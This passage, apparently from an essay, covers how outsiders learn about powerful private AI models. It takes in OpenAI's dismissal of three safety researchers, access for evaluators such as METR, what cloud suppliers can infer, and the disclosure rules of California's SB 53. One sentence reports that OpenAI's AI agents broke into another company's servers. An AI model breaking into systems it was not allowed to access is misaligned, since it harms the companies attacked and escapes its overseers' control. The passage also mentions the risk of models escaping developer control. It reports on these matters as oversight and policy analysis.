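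*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers deny mishandling anything. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate an incident in which its AI agents broke into another company's servers. He said talking to METR was his job. The researchers' letter said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

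Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't said what information it means. Either way, the dismissals made it riskier for staff to talk. The researchers worry that their former colleagues are now afraid to disagree openly about safety. Staff who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably tell it less, which would make a private model easier to hide, whether or not OpenAI intended that.

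Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the public currently hears about safety incidents at AI labs only if the labs choose to disclose them. This is a little too strong, since the press found out about the dismissals and the researchers then published their side. But rivals learned nothing from this about how to build OpenAI's models.

### Suppliers, evaluators and regulators

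Cloud suppliers can see how much computing capacity a firm uses and when, though not normally what it computes. They could guess a good deal from this. A firm that rents a gigawatt of capacity and has almost no customer traffic is clearly using its models for something else. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also develop AI models, so they would have a use for the information, although their contracts restrict what they can do with it.

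Anthropic let METR, an outside evaluator, examine internal data, much of which was left out of the public report. Nolan reports that Amodei wants the law to go further and place evaluators inside AI companies with access like an employee's. He also wants mandatory risk assessments for internal training runs. A few outsiders would then know about any strong private model, but they would have to keep commercial details confidential.

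California already requires some disclosure of internal use. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most strictly to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates. These firms must publish a safety framework that includes how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

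The summaries are exempt from California's public records law. They cover dangers such as a model that escapes its developer's control or helps someone build a biological weapon, so a firm could comply without mentioning its trading profits or training methods. The law also requires a public report on each new frontier model, but only when the developer makes it available to others. Stix and colleagues had found that most of the AI laws and bills they reviewed could be read to count internal use as deployment, but SB 53 defines deployment more narrowly and treats internal use separately.

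SB 53 protects safety staff who tell the authorities about a catastrophic danger, but not an employee who tells a journalist that the firm has a very profitable model.

Because of the revenue threshold, a lab with no income and no large affiliate doesn't have to send the summaries, however capable its model is, though it still has to report critical safety incidents. If it began earning more than $500 million a year from its private model, the stricter rules would apply the following year. By then, a lab with a lead of three to seven months could already have profited from the lead and lost it.
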